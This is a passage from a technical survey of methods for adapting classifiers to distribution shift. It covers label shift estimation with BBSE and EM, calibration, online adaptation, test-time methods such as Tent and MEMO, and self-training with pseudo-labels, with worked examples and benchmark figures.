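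This is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a standard way of fitting a model when some quantities, here the labels, are hidden. It looks for the weights that make the observed target inputs most likely, by maximizing the average of

log Σ_y w_y f_y(x)

where f_y(x) is the network's probability for class y. Alexandari and colleagues proved that this objective is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

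The method depends on the classifier being calibrated. For example, of all the source inputs to which it gives a probability of 80%, 80% should belong to the predicted class. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose two classes are equally common in the source domain, a classifier gets 80% of each right, and class A makes up 90% of the target. The classifier then chooses A for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of target inputs. If its confidence is 80%, matching its accuracy, EM finds the proportion q that solves 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.74, which is 90%. If its confidence is 90%, EM solves 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.74 and gets 80%. More target data would not reduce this error.

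### What both estimators have in common

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, analyze a similar two-class example and find that the error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. They also show that BBSE and EM solve the same problem. Pass every input through some fixed function and call the result z. Under label shift, the distribution of z within each class is the same in both domains, so the right weights satisfy

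Σ_y pₛ(z, y) w_y = pₜ(z) for every z

In BBSE, z is the predicted label. In EM, z is the whole list of predicted probabilities.

These equations identify the weights if the distributions p(z | y) for the different classes are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Suppose the outputs for bronchitis patients had the same distribution as an equal mixture of the outputs for pneumonia patients and healthy patients. Ten more bronchitis patients would then look like five more pneumonia patients and five more healthy ones, and no amount of unlabeled data could distinguish the two cases.

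Garg and colleagues proved that, for a calibrated classifier, this condition is equivalent to having an invertible confusion matrix, computed from predicted probabilities instead of predicted labels. Calibration and invertibility together guarantee that EM converges to the true weights. The classifier must be calibrated on the whole list of probabilities, not just on each class separately. One part of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of target inputs, and another depends on the miscalibration.

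In experiments on synthetic data and small images, the squared error of calibrated EM was between a tenth and a half of that of BBSE, depending on the size of the shift. EM lost this advantage when it was given only the information in the confusion matrix, so the gain comes from the detail in the probabilities. Patients with a probability of disease of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same predicted label, even though the two probabilities are different evidence about prevalence.

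### Calibration decides which estimator wins

Calibration usually takes a small held-out set of labeled source data. Temperature scaling divides all the scores zᵢ by one number T before the softmax, which makes the network more or less confident overall. Alexandari and colleagues found that it often leaves a bias, in that the average probability for a class differs from how often the class occurs. They therefore added one constant per class:

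pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ)

This is bias-corrected temperature scaling. They also started EM from the network's average predictions on the held-out source data instead of the actual class frequencies. If nothing has shifted, EM then stays where it started, even when the probabilities are biased.

Researchers usually simulate label shift by drawing the target proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven they are. In a ten-class example from *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), one class has 44% of the images and six have less than 1% each at α = 0.1. In another, at α = 10, every class has between 6% and 13%.

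Alexandari and colleagues tested three estimators on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with α = 0.1 and 7,000 images each for calibration and testing. All three estimators use the network's probabilities. The next table gives the median squared error in the weights they estimated.

| Estimator | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
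| BBSE with regularized weights | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| EM | 1.80 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

EM goes from worst to best of the three methods as calibration improves, while the other two change much less. The regularized estimator still did better than EM under mild shift (α = 10) with 10,000 images, with an error of 0.073 against 0.088.

Alexandari and colleagues also measured how much the corrected probabilities improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, calibrated EM added about 6 points at α = 0.1, 2 points at α = 1 and less than 1 point at α = 10. They also tested a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs. Its source data was 73% healthy, and on test data that was 50% healthy, EM added 2.0 points without calibration and 3.8 with it.

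Zhang and colleagues propose an estimator that counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. It starts with the most confident target predictions, which are nearly always right if the classifier is good, and counts their labels to get a first estimate of the proportions. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident. For each one, it rescales the probabilities with the current proportions, takes the top label and adds it to the count. A last pass over all inputs with the resulting proportions gives the final estimate. On CIFAR-10 with bias-corrected calibration, 2,500 held-out images and α = 1, the squared error was 0.00057, compared with 0.00123 for EM and 0.00147 for the regularized estimator.

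The new estimator also needs calibration, although Zhang and colleagues argue that a weaker kind is enough. Without calibration, at α = 0.1, its error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0126, compared with 0.0053 for the regularized estimator. With only temperature scaling, it did slightly worse than EM on handwritten digits. These tests cover two small, fairly easy image sets, and the method relies on a classifier that is already accurate.

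A better estimate of the proportions doesn't always make the predictions more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that at α = 0.1, rescaling raised accuracy slightly but sharply lowered the average recall, the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over classes. At larger values, it made no significant difference to accuracy, whereas Alexandari and colleagues reported a gain of 2 points at α = 1. Recall falls because the classifier always chooses the most probable class. Suppose pneumonia drops from 10% of patients to 1%. A patient's probability of 0.8 then falls to about 0.27, and the classifier no longer flags that patient. Under label shift, 0.27 is the correct probability, but a hospital that considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm should flag patients well below 50%.

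### Proportions that keep changing

Class proportions often drift. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of a hospital's MRI scans, in which the mix of injuries changes between the skiing season and the rest of the year. A developer could apply BBSE to a window of recent inputs, but Lipton and colleagues noted that the estimate is outdated if the window is long and noisy if it is short.

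Standard online learning methods normally need to see the correct answer after each prediction. In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) used them without target labels, because under label shift a developer can estimate the expected loss without those labels. In the hospital example, the classifier misses 20% of the sick and raises false alarms for 10% of the healthy, so its error rate at a prevalence of 40% is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 14%, compared with 11% at the source. The same calculation works for any candidate correction. Wu and colleagues could therefore apply online gradient descent, which adjusts the correction slightly after new data to lower the estimated loss, and it proved robust across many patterns of shift.

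Guarantees in this setting concern regret, the extra loss of the adapting classifier compared with an ideal one. Static regret compares it with the best single correction for the whole stream, and dynamic regret with the best correction at every moment. Dynamic regret is the harder standard and more relevant when class proportions change over time. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) covers the case where the developer has labeled data at the start and only unlabeled data afterward. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, achieved optimal dynamic regret without knowing in advance how much the proportions would drift. Their methods often improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

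These methods leave the features unchanged, but *Online Feature Updates* argues for improving them at test time as well. Streams sorted by class are an extreme form of label shift and cause particular trouble for methods that recompute batch statistics, as discussed later in connection with stability.

### When the images change too

All of this depends on the label shift assumption holding. Suppose prevalence at the target hospital is still 10%, but a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier, and the classifier now flags a third of the healthy patients. It flags 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.333 × 0.9, or 38%, of all patients, the same as before, so BBSE would again estimate a prevalence of 40%. The correction would raise a flagged patient's estimated probability of pneumonia from 47% to 84%, when the true figure is now 21%.

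The flagged share alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the images may help. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated w and comparing their features with those of the target inputs, using the same kind of kernel distance as maximum mean discrepancy. If label shift is a good description, the two sets of features should differ only by sampling error. A few labeled outcomes allow a stronger check. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) tests whether incoming labels support a proposed correction, and a developer can look at the result at any time without fixing the sample size in advance. The test doesn't estimate the size of the shift.

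Real shifts often change both the class proportions and the appearance of each class. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed along with treatment, the age of patients and the virus itself. They use the term relaxed label shift for cases where the class proportions may change freely while the appearance of each class changes moderately. Their benchmark varies the target proportions in 14 datasets of images, text and tables, giving 560 pairs of source and target domains. They trained more than 30,000 models with 13 adaptation methods and chose settings by accuracy on held-out source data.

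When the class proportions stayed close to the original ones, the methods often beat a network trained only on source data. Under severe shift (α = 0.5), all of them except Noisy Student, a self-training method, did worse than that network, including feature matching, other self-training methods, and test-time methods such as Tent and recomputing batch normalization statistics. A batch's statistics change when its mix of classes changes, even if every class looks the same, and recomputing them treats this as a change in appearance.

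Garg and colleagues' remedy combines two known techniques and works with almost any adaptation method:

1. Before each pass over the data, resample the source data so that all classes are equally common, and do the same for the target data using the model's current predictions as labels.
2. After training, estimate the target proportions with a label shift estimator and rescale the outputs.

Balancing the classes leaves the adaptation method only the change in appearance to deal with, and rescaling then restores the real proportions. Together, these two steps often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy under large shifts, and they changed accuracy by less than half a point when there was no shift. Feature-matching methods designed for changing proportions, which weight the examples during training, gained less and often did worse than no adaptation. Tent and recomputed statistics, whose accuracy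 had dropped substantially, often became the best methods for images under the most severe shift. However, rescaling slightly hurt these two methods and Noisy Student when the shift was small.

The best combination depended on the kind of data. For images it was FixMatch, a self-training method, with both steps, and for tables it was CDAN with both. For text it was a network trained only on source data, with its outputs rescaled, so adapting the features did not help. Adapted networks also estimated the class proportions better than unadapted ones on images and tables, but not on text. The estimators of these proportions lose their guarantees when the appearance of the classes changes, and Garg and colleagues found that the estimators' success depended on how it changed. They leave open how to predict that success.

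## The case for small updates while the model is in use

Correcting the class proportions does not help with fog, which changes the images within every class. Matching the features of clear and foggy images might help, but it requires the labeled source data and a collection of foggy images before deployment. Test-time adaptation needs neither, because a camera in fog keeps delivering foggy images while the model is in use. Those images show how the network's activations have changed, and correcting a few parameters can recover much of the lost accuracy.

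Nobody can train a model for every condition in advance, and training for one condition can make it worse in another. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) notes that adding Gaussian noise to the training images makes a network more robust to that noise but less robust to fog and low contrast. Once a model is in use, its inputs provide data on the actual condition without any separate collection. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* that large systems already process inputs in batches to use the hardware efficiently. A deployed model therefore has a small unlabeled sample of the target domain some milliseconds before it must make its predictions. Copies of the same model in different places receive different data, and each copy could adapt to its own.

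### Recomputing the normalization statistics

In the earlier example, fog lowered a feature's mean from 2 to 1 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. An activation of 1.5 is then one standard deviation above the foggy average, so the next layer should receive 1 (leaving out the learned scale and shift). With the stored statistics it receives (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5, a below-average value for a feature that is strong for a foggy image.

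Take the blending formula of Schneider and colleagues with a weight N of 16 on the stored statistics, and suppose that a batch of eight foggy images happens to have exactly the true foggy mean and standard deviation. Then

μ = (16 × 2 + 8 × 1) / 24 = 1.67

σ² = (16 × 1 + 8 × 0.25) / 24 = 0.75

and the activation of 1.5 becomes (1.5 − 1.67)/0.87, or −0.19. The next table gives the result for other batch sizes.

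| Statistics used | Mean | Standard deviation | Activation of 1.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored only | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Blend with 1 image | 1.94 | 0.98 | −0.45 |
| Blend with 8 images | 1.67 | 0.87 | −0.19 |
| Blend with 64 images | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Target images only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Raising N reduces the noise from a small batch but keeps more of the old error. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images, and for large batches they dropped the stored statistics. Small batches work better than one might expect because each image supplies a value of each feature at every position.

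The idea of recomputing batch normalization statistics for a new domain dates to AdaBN, a 2016 method, and several groups applied it to corrupted images in 2020. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 71.4% when it adapted to a single image, with the stored training statistics weighted as 16 images. The error fell to 65.0% with eight images and 62.2% with all 50,000. Without the stored statistics, the network needed about eight images to do better than with no adaptation, and the gains leveled off after 16 to 32. Every family of networks they tried (25 networks in total) improved, typically by about 10 points.

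Nado and colleagues got a mean corruption error of 60.28% with batches of 100. The error rose only slightly when they computed the statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches. The network therefore needs information about the corruption, not the statistics of the particular images it is classifying. Reusing the statistics also makes each prediction independent of the other images in its batch. Otherwise, an attacker who can add images to a batch can influence the predictions for the rest, as a later section explains.

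Schneider and colleagues argue that when a network fails on corrupted images, the features it relies on are still there but on the wrong scale. If corruption had destroyed them, rescaling could not restore the network's accuracy. But recomputing the statistics left the error above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that researchers picked because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, so there the problem is the features themselves.

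A batch mean also describes a shift only if the images in the batch share it. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions of ImageNet-C together, recomputing the statistics lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues mixed up to 19 kinds of corruption and still found better calibration than with stored statistics. When the data has shifted little, the stored statistics are better because they come from far more images. On ImageNet-v2, a test set collected by repeating the original procedure for ImageNet, recomputing lowered Nado and colleagues' accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. They also found that recomputing did worse than the stored statistics for a network pretrained on 300 million images, and Schneider and colleagues saw a similar result after pretraining on Instagram images.

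Some networks, such as those with group normalization, have no stored statistics to correct. Group normalization divides the features of a single image into groups and computes a mean and variance within each group, so the other images in the batch have no influence. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalization had a mean corruption error of 72.4%, which is better than batch normalization with stored statistics (76.7%) but much worse than batch normalization with recomputed ones (62.2%). On the shuffled corruptions, however, group normalization had the lower error, 57.3% against 60.9%. Schneider and colleagues suspect that networks without batch normalization have a similar internal shift, but that the weights absorb it, which makes it harder to repair.

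### Tent as an algorithm

Wang and colleagues apply Tent, which also adjusts the scales γ and shifts β, as follows.

1. Before use, discard the stored means and variances, and fix every parameter except the scales and shifts of the normalization layers.
2. Run a batch of test inputs through the network. Each normalization layer computes its mean and variance from the batch, and the network outputs its predictions.
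3. Compute the average entropy of those predictions and its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
4. Take one gradient step that lowers the entropy, and keep the new values for the next batch.

The model makes its predictions for each batch before updating on it, so each batch benefits only from updates on earlier ones. Updating adds one gradient computation per input. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025, and they kept updating without a reset until the stream ended.

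When Tent appeared in 2020, it had the lowest published error on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50, at 44.0%. Recomputing the statistics alone gave 49.9%, and the best single method that changed training instead, by adding adversarial noise to the images, gave 50.2%. Classifying all the images again after adapting to them lowered Tent's error to 42.3%.

On small images, Tent beat methods that had the labeled source data. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, its error was 14.3%, against 18.3% for domain-adversarial training and 16.7% for a method that trained on both domains with rotation and position tasks. Most of Tent's improvement came from recomputing the statistics, which alone cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%. On a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, one pass of Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%, while the two methods with source data reached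 15.0% and 11.1%. Wang and colleagues estimated that Tent used about an eightieth of the computation of those methods. Tent made the network worse on the reverse task, from handwritten digits to house numbers.

Updating more parameters sometimes works better. On VisDA, Tent, which updates only a few, reduced the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, while updating all the layers except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of update sets, however, updating every parameter never improved on the unadapted network, and updating only the last layer helped for a while and then made things worse. Tent's choice of parameters is a compromise between correcting large shifts and limiting the damage from a bad training signal.

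### What lowering the entropy does to a prediction

The gradient of the entropy shows what that signal is. For the score zₖ of class k, the derivative is

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The entropy is 0.898, and the three derivatives are

- −0.6 × (−0.511 + 0.898) = −0.232
- −0.3 × (−1.204 + 0.898) = 0.092
- −0.1 × (−2.303 + 0.898) = 0.140

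A gradient step moves against the derivative, so it raises the first score and lowers the other two. If the scores were the parameters, a step with a learning rate of 1 would change the probabilities to about (0.68, 0.24, 0.08) and reduce the entropy to 0.81.

This calculation doesn't use the true label. With labels, the usual loss has the derivative pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for the others. If the first class is correct, the derivatives are (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the entropy step goes in the same direction. If the second class is correct, they are (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), and the entropy step moves the two leading classes the wrong way. The top class always gains because log pₖ for the most probable class is never below −H, the probability-weighted average of the logs.

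Tent can do better than reinforce each current answer because all inputs share the parameters it updates. A made-up example with one parameter shows this. A network with two classes, A and B, gives each image a single score z. It chooses A when z is positive and assigns A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p). In clear weather, all A images score 2 and all B images score −2. Fog adds 1 to every score, making them 3 and −1. The network may adapt only a shift β that it adds to every score.

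The A images have a derivative of −0.14 and push β up. The B images, which are closer to the boundary, have a derivative of 0.20 and push it down. If both classes are equally common, β falls until the scores are back at 2 and −2, where the two derivatives cancel. The updates remove the effect of the fog without any labels by moving the boundary back to the middle of the gap between the two clusters. This depends on the assumption that few images lie near the true boundary between classes.

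With a stronger fog that adds 2.5, the scores are 4.5 and 0.5. The network now classifies every image as A, both derivatives are negative, and each step pushes all the scores further up. The updates change direction at a shift of about 1.6, when the B images still score −0.4 and every answer is still correct, so accuracy before adaptation doesn't reliably show which way the updates will go. If A makes up 60% of the stream, the two classes' effects on the updates never cancel, and the network drifts toward calling everything A even in clear weather. Real networks have thousands of scales and shifts, so the thresholds will differ, but the example fits the harm that Garg and colleagues saw from Tent when class proportions changed. A later section covers how such drift develops over long streams and what prevents it.

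Lower entropy tends to accompany fewer errors, but the link is weak. Wang and colleagues adapted a network to all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, a version of the benchmark with 100 classes. In most cases both the entropy and the loss measured with the true labels fell, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so a large fall in entropy indicates little about the size of the improvement. A comparison of features is more encouraging, because Tent moved the features of noisy images closer to those of a network that had adapted with the true labels, while recomputing the statistics only made them resemble the features of clean images.

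Adaptation can also reduce accuracy for particular groups while barely changing the average. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports results on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually, but not always, matches the kind of bird. Tent lowered average accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.7%, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 70.9% to 63.5%. Recomputing only the statistics lowered worst-group accuracy to 61.8%.

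### Adapting to a single image

Tent works on batches, but a user may have only one photograph. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) creates a batch by making as many as 128 randomly altered copies of the photograph. It averages the network's predicted probabilities over the copies and takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of that average. It then classifies the original photograph with the updated network and restores the earlier parameters.

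MEMO lowers the entropy of the average prediction across copies of an image, rather than the average of the entropies. Suppose one copy of a photograph gets a probability of 0.98 for "bus" and another gets 0.98 for "truck". Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.10, so the average entropy is also low. But the average prediction is 50% bus and 50% truck, which has an entropy of 0.69. MEMO's loss is therefore small only when the predictions are confident and agree with each other. Requiring agreement helped only a little in practice. On ImageNet-C, Zhang, Levine and Finn found a mean corruption error of 40.6% for a vision transformer with MEMO and 41.2% when they lowered the average of the entropies instead.

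The next table compares the methods on a ResNet-50 and on that transformer, which was trained for robustness and contains some batch normalization layers. The ImageNet-C figures are mean corruption errors, and the others are plain error rates. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | Transformer, ImageNet-C | Transformer, ImageNet-R | Transformer, ImageNet-A |
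|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7% | 63.9% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| Averaging over altered copies, no update | 77.9% | 61.3% | 53.0% | 49.0% | 68.9% |
| Blended statistics, one image | 71.4% | 61.1% | 48.0% | 51.1% | 74.4% |
| MEMO, one image | 69.9% | 58.8% | 40.6% | 43.8% | 69.8% |
| Blended statistics, 256 images | 61.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 51.0% | 78.3% |
| Tent, continuing through the stream | 54.4% | 57.7% | 46.8% | 50.7% | 82.1% |

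When images are corrupted, a batch helps the ResNet-50 far more than altered copies of one image do, probably because a batch shows what the corruption looks like across many scenes. For the transformer, MEMO was the best method on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The images in ImageNet-A share no common shift, and both batch methods made the transformer worse there. MEMO improved it, although averaging predictions over the altered copies did slightly better.

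MEMO may also help where new statistics no longer do. On ImageNet-A, a large network pretrained on billions of Instagram images had an error of 54.9%. Blending in the statistics of a single image raised this to 58.9%, while MEMO without that blending lowered it to 43.2%. Averaging the network's predictions over the copies, without changing the network, lowered the error to 49.1%, about half of MEMO's improvement.

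MEMO is slow. On a ResNet-50, it took about one second per image with 64 copies and 0.10 seconds with four, while blended statistics took 0.025 seconds. With many copies, most of the time is spent making them. Zhang, Levine and Finn made them one at a time, so making them in parallel could narrow the gap. MEMO also changes all the parameters, which appears to be safe only because the network is reset after every image. In preliminary experiments without the reset, the network tended to give every input the same label with full confidence. Test-time training, discussed later with language models, can also update on single inputs.

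### Small updates on transformers

Most vision transformers use layer normalization, which computes the mean and variance from each input separately. They store no training statistics that could be recomputed, so all of the gain has to come from the gradient steps. Tent still applies, because layer normalization has scales and shifts too. Each scale or shift acts on a single channel, or feature, so the update can strengthen or weaken a channel but can't combine information from different ones. *MixTTA* (2026) proposes a low-rank mixing across channels, which combines them with few extra parameters.

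Transformers are easier to adapt with few inputs because layer normalization processes each input separately. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Tent with batches of 1 to 64 images. With batch normalization, accuracy fell severely once batches had fewer than eight images. Accuracy stayed stable at every batch size in a transformer with layer normalization, and in a ResNet-50 with group normalization under moderate corruption. Under the most severe corruption, the ResNet-50 with group normalization did worse with Tent than without it, and its predictions converged on a single class, which the normalization layer does not prevent.

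The results for transformers are larger and more uneven than the early ones for ResNets. Chen and colleagues adapted ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, to ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Accuracy | No adaptation | Tent, in batches | Tent, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 53.2% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| Snow | 22.2% | 17.3% | 37.3% |
| Frost | 26.7% | 19.8% | 40.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 38.9% | 51.9% | 49.2% |

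Tent in batches raised the transformer's accuracy by 13 points on average but lowered it on snow and frost, where the starting accuracy was among the lowest. Using one image at a time gave a slightly smaller average gain but improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions. Small batches ruin the statistics of batch normalization, but here they did less harm than larger ones. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, and differences in the size and number of steps may be part of the reason.

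The choice of inputs seems to matter more than the batch size. EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, updates only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold, and it reached 63.9% on the same transformer. Chen and colleagues' own method also pulls each feature vector toward the classifier weights of its most plausible classes, and it reached 66.5%. This is 14.6 points above Tent with a similarly small update, so Tent's figures understate what small updates can do on a transformer. Liang and colleagues list many other replacements for plain entropy minimization. Some methods raise the entropy for inputs that appear to belong to none of the known classes, since any confident answer would be wrong.

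*When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) introduces CARVE, a method for models that match three-dimensional scans with written descriptions of disease. Like Tent, CARVE updates only normalization scales and shifts, but it does so only in selected transformer blocks and resets them for every scan. Like MEMO, it makes slightly altered copies of the input. It keeps the copies whose predictions have the lowest entropy, for example two of eight, which also saves memory because only these need gradients.

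A scan can show several diseases at once, so pushing all the probability onto one class would be a mistake. CARVE therefore treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no question with the entropy

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and averages this over the diseases to rank the versions. It then estimates how many diseases the scan shows, and the update concentrates on that number of top-ranked answers.

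## The case for retraining on the model's own labels

Tent changes less than 1% of a network's parameters, so it mostly rescales features the network already has. A network trained on photographs may need new features to recognize clip art, and learning those takes many labeled examples. Self-training uses the network's own predictions as the labels. If the network already classifies most target images correctly, and images that look alike usually belong to the same class, the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones during training.

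Suppose that a network recognizes 90 of 100 foggy buses and labels the other 10 as trucks. Training it on those 100 labels can correct the 10 mistakes, even though the labels are its own answers, if the mistakes resemble the other buses and training also pushes the network to treat similar images alike. The easiest way to fit the data is then to label all 100 as buses. But if the 10 mistakes are buses seen from behind, which look more like trucks than like other buses, nothing in the labels would correct them.

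### The loop and its choices

Self-training uses a teacher, which supplies the labels, and a student, which trains on them. Both usually start as copies of the source model.

1. The teacher predicts a class for every target image.
2. The developer drops the images on which the teacher's confidence is below some threshold.
3. The student trains on the remaining images, with the teacher's predictions as labels.
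4. The student becomes the new teacher, and the loop starts again.

The pseudo-labels can be hard or soft. A hard label gives all the probability to the teacher's top class, while a soft label keeps the teacher's probabilities. If the student and teacher both make the earlier prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), training on the hard label raises the probability of the top class, as a true label would. The soft label equals the student's own prediction, so the gradient is zero. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, point out that a model always minimizes the loss on its own soft labels, so training may never update it. Soft labels can still change the student if its predictions differ from the teacher's, for instance because it sees altered copies of the images.

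Raising the confidence threshold gives cleaner labels but fewer of them, and it favors easy classes. If a teacher is much more confident on buses than on trucks, a threshold of 0.9 may keep most buses and few trucks, and the student will then predict "bus" too often. Class balancing avoids this by keeping the same share of images for each predicted class, such as the most confident half.

Another way to deal with wrong labels is a loss that tolerates them. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, train on hard labels with the generalized cross-entropy

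(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the student's probability for the pseudo-label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss −log p, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The usual loss pushes up the score of the labeled class with a strength of 1 − p, and the tolerant loss with a strength of p^q (1 − p). For q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, the push falls from 0.75 to 0.375. For p = 0.81 it only falls from 0.19 to 0.17. A label that the student considers unlikely therefore has about half its usual influence.

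Rusak and colleagues compared these choices on a ResNet-50, using four kinds of corruption set aside for tuning. Without adaptation, the mean corruption error was 69.5%.

| Labels | No threshold | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 60.1% | – | – |
| Hard | 53.8% | 51.9% | 52.4% |
| Hard, with tolerant loss | 49.7% | 49.9% | 51.8% |

A threshold helped a little with the usual loss, but training on every image worked best with the tolerant loss. Some methods use an average of the student's past weights as the teacher, which makes the labels steadier. This is one defense against error accumulation (covered in a later section), which Xiao and Snoek describe as a weakness of both pseudo-labels and entropy minimization. Language models can also train on their own labels, such as the majority vote among several of their answers, as another section explains.

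### Entropy minimization as a form of self-training

The loss on soft labels is −Σₖ pₖ(teacher) log pₖ(student). If the teacher and the student are always the same network, this loss is the entropy that Tent minimizes. The gradient is no longer zero, because a step changes the label as well as the prediction. All of the entropy gradient calculated earlier for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) comes from the change in the label.

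Goyal and co-authors arrived at the same connection from a different direction in 2022. Their method, which *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) analyzes, derives the pseudo-label from the loss that trained the source model. Many losses for scores z and a label y have the form

f(z) − Σₖ yₖzₖ

For the usual classification loss, f(z) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ). A well-trained model's scores nearly minimize this loss on source inputs, so its derivative there is about zero, which means that yₖ ≈ ∂f/∂zₖ. On target inputs the label is unknown, but the right-hand side can still be calculated, and it serves as the conjugate pseudo-label. Putting it into the loss gives

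f(z) − Σₖ zₖ ∂f/∂zₖ

For the usual cross-entropy loss, ∂f/∂zₖ is the predicted probability pₖ, and the expression equals the entropy. Minimizing entropy is therefore self-training with the pseudo-labels that match this loss. For a model trained with the squared loss, f(z) = ½ Σₖ zₖ², so the pseudo-labels are the scores themselves, and the expression to minimize is −½ Σₖ zₖ².

Rusak and colleagues also analyzed which versions are stable, using a linear model and two data points. They divided the student's and the teacher's scores by separate temperatures before the softmax. With pseudo-labels, the scores can't all shrink to zero if the student's temperature is higher than the teacher's. For entropy minimization, it's enough that the student's temperature is more than half of the teacher's. Hard labels correspond to a teacher temperature near zero, so they meet the condition. Simulations on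 CIFAR-10-C showed roughly the same boundaries, although a linear model with two data points is a drastic simplification of a network.

### When correct labels outweigh wrong ones

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned the argument about similar images into a theorem. They call two images neighbors if some alteration of one, such as cropping or recoloring, nearly coincides with some alteration of the other. A class i has the expansion property with constants a and c if every group V that makes up at most a share a of the class satisfies

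Pᵢ(neighbors of V) ≥ min(c Pᵢ(V), 1)

Here Pᵢ is the probability that a random image from class i is in the group. In words, the neighborhood of every small group of buses contains at least c times as many buses as the group.

In the example of 100 buses with 10 wrong labels and c = 4, the neighborhood of the 10 mislabeled buses contains at least 40 buses, so at least 30 of them have the correct label. A classifier that gives neighbors the same class can keep the 10 wrong labels only if it also calls the other 30 buses trucks, which contradicts 30 pseudo-labels. Classifying all 100 buses correctly contradicts only 10.

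The theorem requires that the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of each class and that c is greater than 3 for groups up to that size. It also needs the classes to be well separated, so that only a small share μ of images could change their true class under an alteration. The student must minimize a weighted sum of its disagreements with the pseudo-labels and of its inconsistencies between altered copies. Its error is then at most

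2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c can count for no more than one divided by the largest share of wrong labels in any class. If the pseudo-labels are wrong for 20% of every class, c = 5 and μ = 0.4%, the student's error is at most 10% + 1%, or 11%. At c = 3 the first factor would be 1, and the theorem would promise no improvement.

Expansion is hard to check on real data because it is a property of all the images that could occur, and the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues therefore looked at images from BigGAN, an image-generating network, and found that typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbors. The buses seen from behind show how the condition can fail, because a group whose neighborhood contains only itself has c = 1.

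### SHOT and adaptation without the source data

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) introduced SHOT, the best-known method for source-free adaptation, for cases where the source images are private or too large to send. For VisDA, for example, the images take up about 7.9 gigabytes and the trained model takes up 0.17.

SHOT freezes the last layer of the source model, which turns features into class scores, and trains the rest on the target images. The frozen layer preserves some information about the missing source data, since its weights indicate where the source features of each class lay. The target features have to move to those locations, guided by three terms in the loss.

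- The average entropy of the predictions should be low, so that each prediction is confident.
- The entropy of the average prediction should be high, so that the predictions vary across images.
- The predictions should match pseudo-labels that come from clusters of target features.

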